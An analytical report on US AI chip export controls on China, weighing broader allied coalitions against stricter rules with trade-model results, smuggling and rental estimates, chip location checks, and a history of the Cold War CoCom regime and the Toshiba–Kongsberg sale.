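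All these figures assume that a new member adopts measures as severe as everyone else's, and that no one leaves or weakens the rules because it joined. Real coalitions often have to loosen their rules to gain members, and the Dutch and Japanese chip controls are looser than the American ones. A rough calculation from the simulated losses suggests that the benefit of recruiting China would be cancelled if the enlarged coalition's measures were weakened enough to do 43% less damage to Iran, or 18% less to Russia. If recruiting China meant weakening the measures by a quarter, they would still do more damage to Iran than before it joined, but less to Russia.

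Models give different results for China joining the measures against Russia. Mahlstein, McDaniel and colleagues (2022) simulated an allied trade embargo on Russia. Chowdhry and colleagues report that, in those results, China's involvement does only marginal extra harm to Russia but significantly increases the losses of China and the allies. In *Brothers in Arms*, China would lose only about 0.02% of its welfare by joining, and the existing members would lose slightly less than before.

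The estimates of China's costs may differ partly because an embargo would cost China more than copying the partial sanctions of 2014. That difference in measures can't easily explain the disagreement about Russia's loss, because the table suggests that extra members matter more under an embargo. The models probably differ in how easily Russia can replace its trade with China, or in another assumption that affects Russia's loss. Until someone runs both models on the same scenario, the 22% remains one model's estimate.

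### From national losses to computing power

National welfare is a poor measure of access to chips. In the model, households spend a fixed share of their income on each industry's goods. If sanctions triple prices in an industry that takes 1% of spending, households buy two-thirds less from it, but their overall welfare falls by only about 1.1%. A control on AI chips could therefore remove most of a country's supply and barely reduce its welfare, at least at first. Conversely, a country could lose several per cent of its welfare through food and oil and still have as many chips as before.

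The model's industries are also too broad. It divides the entire economy into 65, so AI chips share a category with ordinary electronics, and the model treats that whole category as something many countries can make. It has no separate category for a product with only one maker, such as an EUV machine. It also leaves out the years it takes to build a new chip factory. In the model, workers move freely between industries, and an outside supplier can expand as soon as it becomes the cheapest.

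A less obvious difference is that broader participation in the Iran sanctions worked largely by removing buyers. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Italy and Greece did Iran the most damage, probably in large part because they stopped buying its oil, and China's participation would presumably matter for a similar reason. Chip controls restrict what other countries sell to the target, not what it exports. The multiple of 2.6 therefore combines the effect of closing markets to Iran's exports with the effect of removing alternative suppliers, and only the second applies to chip controls.

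*On the design of effective sanctions* (Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim, 2022) is closer to chip controls. It examines which exports to Russia to ban, using the American and European restrictions of 2022 as its case. According to Chowdhry and colleagues' summary, coordinating export bans in a broad coalition can raise the cost to Russia while adding little to the members' own costs. This supports breadth in a model where the target loses supplies but keeps its customers. The choice of product also matters. A coalition that holds nearly all the supply of one machine and half the supply of another would do better to ban the first completely than to restrict both by the same moderate amount. However, the paper measures economic cost to Russia and does not study AI chips.

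The finding from *Brothers in Arms* that best carries over to chip controls is that the gain depends on the starting point. AI chips, whose foreign supply American rules already cover, are more like the Russian case. Etching tools before Japan and the Netherlands acted in 2023 were more like the Iranian one. The resemblance suggests where the larger gain may be, but it doesn't justify applying the paper's multiples to chips or tools.

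The model also can't compare a one-year control with a ten-year control, because it includes only the settled states of the economy before and after a change, not how long the change takes. It holds each country's underlying productivity, λ, fixed, so an embargoed Russia never learns to make what it used to import. That is a serious omission for AI chips, because much of the disagreement is about how fast Chinese firms learn.

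### Models in which the target responds

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon, Oh and colleagues (2026) that does include such learning. In that model, excessive stringency speeds up the rival's innovation. The reasoning is familiar from economics. A firm that can still buy a good foreign product, even at a higher price, has limited reason to spend heavily on developing its own. If the foreign product disappears, the same research becomes much more valuable. Beyond some level of strictness, further tightening may therefore reduce the target's access in the short run but increase it in the long run.

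This looks like a point for breadth over stringency, but I'd be wrong to treat it as one without asking what creates the incentive.

A firm has more reason to innovate when the foreign product costs more. A wider coalition raises that cost just as a stricter rule does, so it should also lead to more research in the target country. The risk found in the model therefore applies to any control that works well, whether governments strengthened it by widening the coalition or by tightening the rule.

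There is direct evidence that Chinese firms respond this way. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian products with military applications, comparing listed products with those the rule only just left out. Firms that had relied on the listed products sharply cut imports of them. These firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1%, their patenting by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Their patents in related technologies rose by 65.1%, and those on other subjects by 41.6%.

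These effects are large, but they don't confirm the model. Liu and colleagues compare controlled products with uncontrolled ones, so their results can't show whether a very strict control provokes more innovation than a moderate one. Turning a patent into a working substitute also takes much more work, especially for products as difficult to make as EUV machines.

Two other models follow the United States and China over repeated rounds, using a technique called Q-learning. A simulated player keeps a score, Q, for each action it could take in each situation, and updates the score after every round:

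Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action and r is the immediate reward. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the best score available in the next situation, γ sets how much the player values future rewards, and α sets how quickly it learns. Suppose an action has a score of 10, earns a reward of 4 and leads to a situation whose best score is also 10. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the action's new score is 10.3, and the player becomes slightly more likely to repeat it.

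Woods (2023), in *When the chips are down*, applies a version of this to a signalling game, in which each country's moves also reveal something about its intentions to the other. The players learn by trial and error, so Woods does not have to assume that either government is perfectly rational. The simulated outcomes point to a risk that the contest will undermine existing multilateral arrangements and split the world's technology industry. The game has only two players, so it cannot measure the effect of recruiting the Netherlands or Japan.

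The other model, set out in *Appendix 3. Mathematical Formulation of the Simulation*, adds three equations to the learning process:

dX/dt = a(Z) − b(Y)

dY/dt = c(X) − d·Y²

dZ/dt = e(X, Y)

X is the intensity of US export controls, Y is China's investment in its own technology, and Z is the state of the global technology regime, which can move towards a split. Stricter controls increase the pressure on China to invest, c(X), while the squared term, dY², makes each further increase in investment harder to sustain. If controls stay at one level, investment settles at √(c(X)/d), so a fourfold increase in the pressure to invest only doubles investment. In the simulation, Chinese investment grows rapidly and then slows, while the intensity of US controls fluctuates and the global regime gradually splits.

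The equations assume that controls stimulate Chinese investment, so that part of the result isn't evidence that they do. The equations also use X for both the intensity of the controls and their effectiveness, since Chinese investment lowers X by making the controls less effective. Comparing stringency with anything else would require separating the two. The Q-learning models include time, which the trade model lacks, but neither has a variable for coalition size. Yea (2024) likewise uses a game to study how the United States and China balance security against economic benefit when each can restrict exports the other needs.

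### Which coalitions form

The trade simulations assume a coalition and calculate its effects. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, instead ask which actors would choose to work together. They built a test of how well language models predict the course of public policies, with the US chip controls of October 2022 as the running example.

In that case study, language models played 13 actors. The method gives each agent a profile built from dated public records, such as company filings, lobbying disclosures and past policy positions. Each agent also has private evidence about how the policy affects it. Over several rounds, the agents choose whom to approach and make specific proposals, stating what they offer, what they want in return and why acting together would be better than acting alone. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both US and Chinese actors.

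The result is plausible, but models that had probably read about the chip dispute were unlikely to produce a different one. Le and colleagues keep later events out of the material they give the agents, but acknowledge that this can't remove what a model learned in training. They also check the coalitions against recorded commitments, which is a better test than asking whether the conversation sounds realistic. Interacting agents that each handled part of the problem predicted the effects on each actor no better than a single model trained on the same records. The agents' main advantage was that their exchanges showed how a coalition might form.

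The benchmark scores whether a policy passes, which actors it affects and whether each gains or loses. Its most important limit for comparing breadth with stringency is that it doesn't score the size of those gains and losses, or the quantity of chips that reaches China. A correct prediction that Japan would join the United States would help a diplomat decide whom to approach, but the diplomat couldn't use the benchmark to learn how much computing power Japan's participation would deny China.

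## What stricter rules add

The United States can tighten its chip controls by lowering the performance limit above which a chip needs a licence, listing more items, barring more buyers, granting fewer licences or catching more violators. Computing power has reached China through weaknesses in all five areas, and researchers have roughly estimated how much came through the main ones. These estimates are better evidence on the effect of stricter rules than the trade simulations, which don't count chips.

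### The performance limit and the chips just below it

How strict a performance limit is depends on the best chip a designer can build within it. Under the 2022 limits, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips than the A100 and H100 but roughly the same processing power. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS restricted those chips too.

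To add up different chips, analysts convert each one into H100 equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's. The A800s and H800s come to about 155,000 H100 equivalents.

Since October 2023 the main limit has been 4,800 TPP. A lower limit covers chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, and it starts at 1,600 TPP according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Without it, a designer could divide one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of an H100's processing power, or roughly 2,400 TPP, so a buyer now needed almost seven to match one H100.

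Chinese firms still bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence. Together they equal about 224,000 H100s, more than the A800s and H800s combined, though demand for AI chips had also grown a great deal by then. The 2023 limit mainly raised the price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 purchases at almost $18 billion, or about $80,000 for the processing power of one H100. The H100s in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases cost about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price, so for a buyer who cared only about processing power, the limit more than tripled the price of legal chips.

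Many buyers valued the H20 for its unusually fast memory, which ChinaTalk says arguably makes it better than the H100 at running finished models. A limit on processing power therefore hinders training models more than running them, and counting H20s in H100 equivalents understates their value to those buyers.

The effect of export controls depends a lot on where officials set the limit on chip performance. When officials were considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a newer chip than the H20, the American think tank IFP calculated that it would be more than 12 times as powerful. IFP argued that Chinese developers could have used it to build AI supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost.

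### Which chips trained DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, but sources disagree about which chips it used for its models. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, attributes DeepSeek's leading models to A100-era Nvidia chips that predate the controls or to chips rented abroad. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips that the United States restricts, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

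These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because DeepSeek has trained several models and an H800 needs a licence today but didn't when Nvidia was selling it. But the remedies differ. Only an earlier rule could have kept A100s from a company that bought them before October 2022. A better limit would have stopped the H800 sales, and a rule on renting might have stopped the rentals. If DeepSeek also obtained chips illegally, only enforcement could have prevented that. Recruiting another supplier country would have made little difference in any of these cases.

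The controls constrained DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek still released R1 a few months later.

### Items, buyers and licences

Adding an item to the control list has the most effect when other products depend on that item. In mid-2025, most of the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's AI processors came from abroad, some of it through smugglers, according to AI Frontiers. The American control on memory therefore limits the chips China makes as well as those it imports. The list fails when buyers can get the same capability in a form it doesn't cover. Chinese companies, for example, could do so by renting computing power until November 2026.

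Barring a named buyer works only if suppliers know whom they are dealing with. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, yet AI Frontiers reports that until 2024 a shell company working with it illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC. The November 2026 rule on renting is meant to avoid this problem by covering any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Suppliers must also keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A new shell company can't easily evade such a rule, but the rule relies on chip sellers to investigate their customers' customers.

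Licensing policy can matter more than either list. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for H200 sales. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even so, ChinaTalk estimates that the 879,000 chips BIS had approved by May have about twice the processing power of all the AI chips Chinese firms had legally bought abroad since 2020.

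Most of the approved chips don't seem to have reached China, mainly because the Chinese government held them up. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The looser American policy therefore added far less to China's computing power than it could have, but Washington doesn't control how long Beijing will withhold approval.

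Some members of Congress want to limit the president's discretion. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would require a licence for chips above one performance limit and ban sales of chips above a higher limit to countries of concern. Congress could also block an individual licence by joint resolution. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed the view that it would handicap Trump in dealing with China.

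### How many chips smugglers have delivered

Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, so researchers have to estimate the total. Epoch AI used two methods. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe were smuggled, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It lowered that figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to include undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sold, which gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

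The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling escapes notice. Epoch AI assumes in its central case that a quarter comes to light, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of chips went to a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later found at its sites. Epoch AI allows that none of these may have gone to China.

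ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers delivered about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, though the true number could be several times higher or lower. The three estimates broadly agree, but they aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public.

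Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. This gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. The cases researchers can document from public records are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, which it considers almost certainly an understatement.

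The timing of chip smuggling suggests that stricter limits encouraged it. Gregory Allen told a House committee in written testimony that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. Chinese firms had little reason to smuggle H100s while they could buy H800s legally. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of chips entered China illegally in roughly the three months after Washington restricted the H20. Epoch AI converts this into about 44,000 H100 equivalents, roughly what the H20 had supplied in an average quarter. Some of that smuggling would presumably have happened without the new restriction, but a lower performance limit still denies China much less computing power if enforcement stays the same.

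### Rented computing power and the total

Estimates of rented computing power are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower figure is the sum of reported rentals. For the upper one, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those that went to China, to companies that don't rent out chips and to leading American AI developers. King thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower figure.

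ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 1 million. ChinaTalk adds up ranges for data centres known to serve Chinese companies, mostly in Southeast Asia, and increases the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The table shows this alongside ChinaTalk's estimates for the other sources.

| Source of China's computing power | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
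| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk article separately estimated the computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also reached about 2.8 million. Its author describes the method as largely guesswork and warns that both figures could be wrong and match only by coincidence. AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, apparently because state-owned firms bought many of them without knowing much about how to run a data centre.

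ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. It also describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan. At about 2.5 H100 equivalents each, those chips provide roughly 50 times the computing power threshold above which the November 2026 rule requires a licence.

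The rule is therefore strict enough to cover the big deals, and it also applies to chips already installed abroad. Smaller rentals remain legal, as does renting for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS earlier supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because the agency thought it needed new powers from Congress. It is too early to know how much rented computing power China will lose.

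### The case for firm American rules

By ChinaTalk's median estimates, about two-thirds of China's computing power comes from American-designed chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented, and the rest comes from Chinese-designed chips. The estimates include no chips designed in third countries. If the main weakness of the controls were that suppliers in those countries replaced the blocked American chips, the estimates should include some chips designed there.

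The best evidence for analysts who put firm rules and enforcement first is that China can't yet produce good substitutes in volume for chokepoint technologies such as chips, memory and the links between chips. FDD argues that the United States should concentrate on these chokepoints for that reason. Rhodium Group's estimate that enforcement and an end to H200 licences could double the American advantage in 2027 also depends on China's lack of substitutes. Weak enforcement contributed even to the third of China's computing power that comes from its own chips, since Huawei used foreign memory and chips that TSMC made for its shell company.

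The two-thirds figure is not a forecast of what perfect rules would remove, because Chinese firms had bought about 63,000 H100 equivalents before the first controls, and firms that lost access to American chips would buy more Chinese ones. Strict rules also need some help from the foreign countries that host data centres, many of which supply no chips. American officials can't simply inspect data centres in Malaysia or Japan, for example, so strict rules on renting depend on what happens there. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA.

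FDD also argues that the controls already work despite smuggling, because smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, cost more and come without warranties or updates. Training a large model requires thousands of matching chips that run reliably for weeks. This argument fits grey-market dealers who sell a few hundred chips at a time, but not the Super Micro case, in which Epoch AI estimates that about 80,000 chips were diverted. If prosecutors are right about that case, smugglers can supply enough chips for a large data centre. That makes enforcement more important, but it also gives less reason to share FDD's confidence in the present controls.

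### Checking where chips are

Catching smuggling requires noticing when a chip is no longer where it should be. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reported that by early December it was on its way into the annual defence bill but was not yet law.

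The Act's options include inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). How quickly a chip responds to a signal can show roughly where it is. If it answers a query from a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from that server, because no signal travels faster than light.

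Nvidia's industry association called requirements for location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the checks. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia has since announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for American government audits. This makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible, although a system that works with cooperative customers may not stop determined smugglers.

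The Act's effect will depend on which checks the Commerce Department chooses. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes that the March text would accept "periodic" audits. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, so Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The text also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and the department would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable".

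Location checks don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because a rented chip stays where it is supposed to be. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, these companies get more than twice as much computing power from renting abroad as from smuggled chips, so the November rule may matter more than the Act.

The Senate has also passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in successful cases, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowers could expose both smuggling and illegal renting, since both usually need help from employees who know about them.

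### What strict rules cost American firms

Strict rules can do harm if American chipmakers lose sales and then spend less on research. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue, because customers already wanted more chips than the company could supply. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports both views.

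Kress had a reason to reassure investors, but the argument is sound while Nvidia sells everything it can make, because each chip it can't sell to a Chinese customer goes to someone else. IFP used the same reasoning to argue against selling China the B30A, since those sales would leave fewer chips for American buyers when supply is fixed. Direct sales to China are also small. Licensed sales there brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If supply catches up with demand, the Jefferies forecast will become more plausible.

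Another objection is that scarcity leads Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips. AI Frontiers reports that they have found ways around the lack of high-end chips, but nobody knows how much of this the controls caused. Chips are expensive everywhere, so American developers look for efficient methods too. They can also adopt any method that a Chinese company publishes and use it on far more chips. Efficiency gains make the quality of models depend less on computing power, but they don't show that stricter rules fail to limit computing power.

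CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compares research and development spending in the two years before and after each control at the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor share index in September 2024. Schumacher used what managers told investors to decide which companies the controls had affected. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both increased their spending by about 30%. Patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others. Patent offices publish applications only after 18 months, so the study has no patent figures for 2022.

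This result does not show that the controls stimulated research. The 2022 rules applied to chips and tools for AI data centres, and sales of those were booming, so the companies most affected by the controls had the most new money to spend. They might have spent even more without the controls. Schumacher himself gives this explanation, along with government subsidies, the firms' strong market positions and their continued access to innovative customers such as TSMC. The choice of companies may also understate the harm from the controls, because a firm that they had badly damaged by 2024 could have dropped out of the index.

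The study is evidence against the claim that the controls quickly caused serious harm to American and allied research, but it can't rule out slower damage. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that Schumacher cites looked at American export controls across all industries since 1997 and found lower profits and employment at affected firms. Chinese customers may also replace American suppliers permanently, and two years of data on research spending would show little of that loss.

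## CoCom, the Cold War coalition against the Soviet bloc

The estimates for chips cover only a few years and concern mostly American rules. The best record of a coalition that lasted decades comes from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its allies used it to restrict sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from the start of 1950 to 1994.

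### How CoCom worked

In 1949, Britain and France led the effort to persuade other European governments to adopt common restrictions. By January 1950, according to Casey's history, they had agreed on lists with the United States, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark and Norway. Canada, West Germany, Portugal, Greece, Turkey and Japan joined later. Spain followed in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17.

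CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty. Its members kept even its existence secret until 1953, when Washington disclosed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies weren't helping. Casey explains that secrecy protected European governments from opposition at home and let them deny to Moscow that they were taking part. CoCom never published its lists, so researchers had to reconstruct them by comparing the members' national lists.

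CoCom kept three lists, for nuclear goods, for weapons and for civilian goods with military uses. Every member had to consent to any change. According to Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, an item belonged on the third list if its main use was in making weapons, if it contained know-how that would significantly help to make them, or if the Soviet bloc was short of it and unlikely to overcome the shortage.

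A member could sell some of the less sensitive items at its own discretion. For the most sensitive ones it had to ask for an exception, and a single objection could block the sale, so each government could veto its competitors' exports. Its partners noticed that the United States both asked for the most exceptions and cast the most vetoes.

A French minister who refused a sale could be fairly confident that a German or Italian firm would not make it instead, but CoCom had no means of checking this. It had about a dozen permanent staff, an annual budget of roughly $500,000 and no power to punish anyone. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and left enforcement to its own customs officers and police. The main shared safeguard was a certificate in which the importing country's government promised that the goods would arrive and that nobody would re-export them without permission.

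Wrubel describes a 1976 case that shows how CoCom's controls could fail. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then changed its mind because a French firm was selling similar machines, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom turned the request down because France, which was also a member, had never admitted to the sales. The Soviet Union got its presses from the French firm, and only Cyril Bath lost business.

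Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were outside CoCom, but they made some of the listed goods and served as routes for others. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *US Tech Export Controls on China*, the United States had 24 bilateral arrangements with non-members by the late 1980s, which those countries accepted to keep their access to Western technology. These arrangements increased CoCom's breadth without adding members.

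### Longer lists and reluctant partners

American officials often wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy, while the Europeans wanted to withhold only goods with a clear military use. The Korean War and the Soviet atomic bomb led them to agree on a wide embargo for a few years. Washington had the tightest restrictions, and American exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to withhold aid from countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The Europeans still got CoCom to lift controls on many items by the mid-1950s.

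During the Korean War the allies set up a sister committee, ChinCom, to run a stricter embargo on China, which barred goods that they were willing to sell to the Soviet Union. After the armistice of 1953 this became hard to defend, since China could get the same goods through its Soviet ally while British and Japanese exporters lost the trade. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and other members soon did the same. The United States kept its own near-total embargo until the early 1970s, but because the rules elsewhere were much looser, the extra American strictness cannot have denied China much that Britain or Japan also made.

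The restrictions that survived were narrower. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with the present controls on China, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge that it worked reasonably well in the 1960s. Discipline weakened in the 1970s as relations with Moscow improved, and the number of exceptions rose into the thousands each year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance. As Washington sought more exceptions for its own firms, its partners sought more for theirs.

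In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that the lists focused on the wrong things. A country that learns how to make computers is no longer limited to the ones it can buy, so the Bucy Report recommended concentrating controls on detailed instructions for design and manufacture, on "keystone" equipment for making and testing products, and on products that came with a lot of technical information. Today's restrictions on chipmaking equipment follow the same reasoning.

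Controlling know-how also made the lists longer, because know-how is much harder than a finished weapon to label as military. The Pentagon's new list of critical technologies eventually ran to 800 pages. By 1988 the main American control list had 214 categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its partners to restrict personal computers, though The Economist remarked that anybody could buy them "at a thousand different places". Washington also tried to stop European firms from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline, but their governments told them to go ahead.

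Lind and Mastanduno find that where American rules were stricter than the allies', the Soviet military continued to obtain technology and American firms lost sales to European and Japanese ones. We would expect this from the supplier-share arithmetic for goods with several makers. But the allies were sometimes stricter than the United States. CoCom refused an American request to relax controls in the Cyril Bath case, and in the 1970s American requests for exceptions loosened the embargo as much as any other member's.

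### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

CoCom's most famous failure began with an American spy ring and had nothing to do with a missing member. John Walker, a former US Navy submariner, and his family told the Soviet Union how accurately the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Propeller blades make noise when they cause sharp pressure changes in the water and when they cut through the hull's wake. Shaping the blades more precisely reduces the noise, but the Soviet navy needed better machine tools to do that.

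Early in 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, which owned just over half of its shares. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, agreed to supply the computers to guide the machines, and C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export. In 1981 the parties signed five contracts covering the equipment, spare parts and service.

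According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the first order that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg delivered was for four milling machines costing $17.4 million in total. Each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across by moving along nine axes at once. CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for a similarly simple machine. The first two machines were working in a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983. Four five-axis machines, worth $10.7 million and disguised as drilling equipment, were in use there by late 1984.

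Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install them, but no Japanese inspector questioned the licence. Japanese newspapers reported that a ministry official had written Toshiba Machine a memo on how to get round the CoCom rules.

Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In the Japanese version, Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow demanded money for his silence, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had worked out the sale from a series of clues. According to King's College London, one clue was that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Both accounts may be true. The public learned of the sale from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

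Nobody has established how much damage it did. King's College London puts the alleged cost at anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. A Pentagon official, whose department had an anti-submarine budget to defend, estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover its advantage. Senator Jesse Helms, arguing for punishment, told the Senate that NATO's specialists had once been able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them only from 10 miles.

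The submarines also became quieter for other reasons. The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* reports that some naval circles called one quieter class the "Walker submarines", after the spy. Wrubel credits the Soviet Union with advances of its own. Toshiba's American lawyers reported that company staff had seen machines from a French firm, Forest Line, when they installed Toshiba's equipment in 1983. A government source replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that the submarines had begun to go quiet only after the Japanese machines arrived. That timing is evidence against the French machines being the main cause, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the Japanese machines and how much from better designs introduced in the same years.

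Washington was divided about how to respond. A member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and others called for a ban on the company's products. A government paper in the CIA's archive opposed mandatory trade sanctions because working with Japan, Norway and the rest of CoCom would do more good. Congress imposed sanctions anyway in the trade act of 1988, which barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and shut their parent companies out of federal contracts for the same period. Multinational Monitor (1987) observed that the affair had also weakened the American campaign for looser export controls.

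The two allied governments acted faster. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, lengthened prison terms for violations and promised to double its team of 34 inspectors. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Six officials had been running Norway's whole licensing system, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office.

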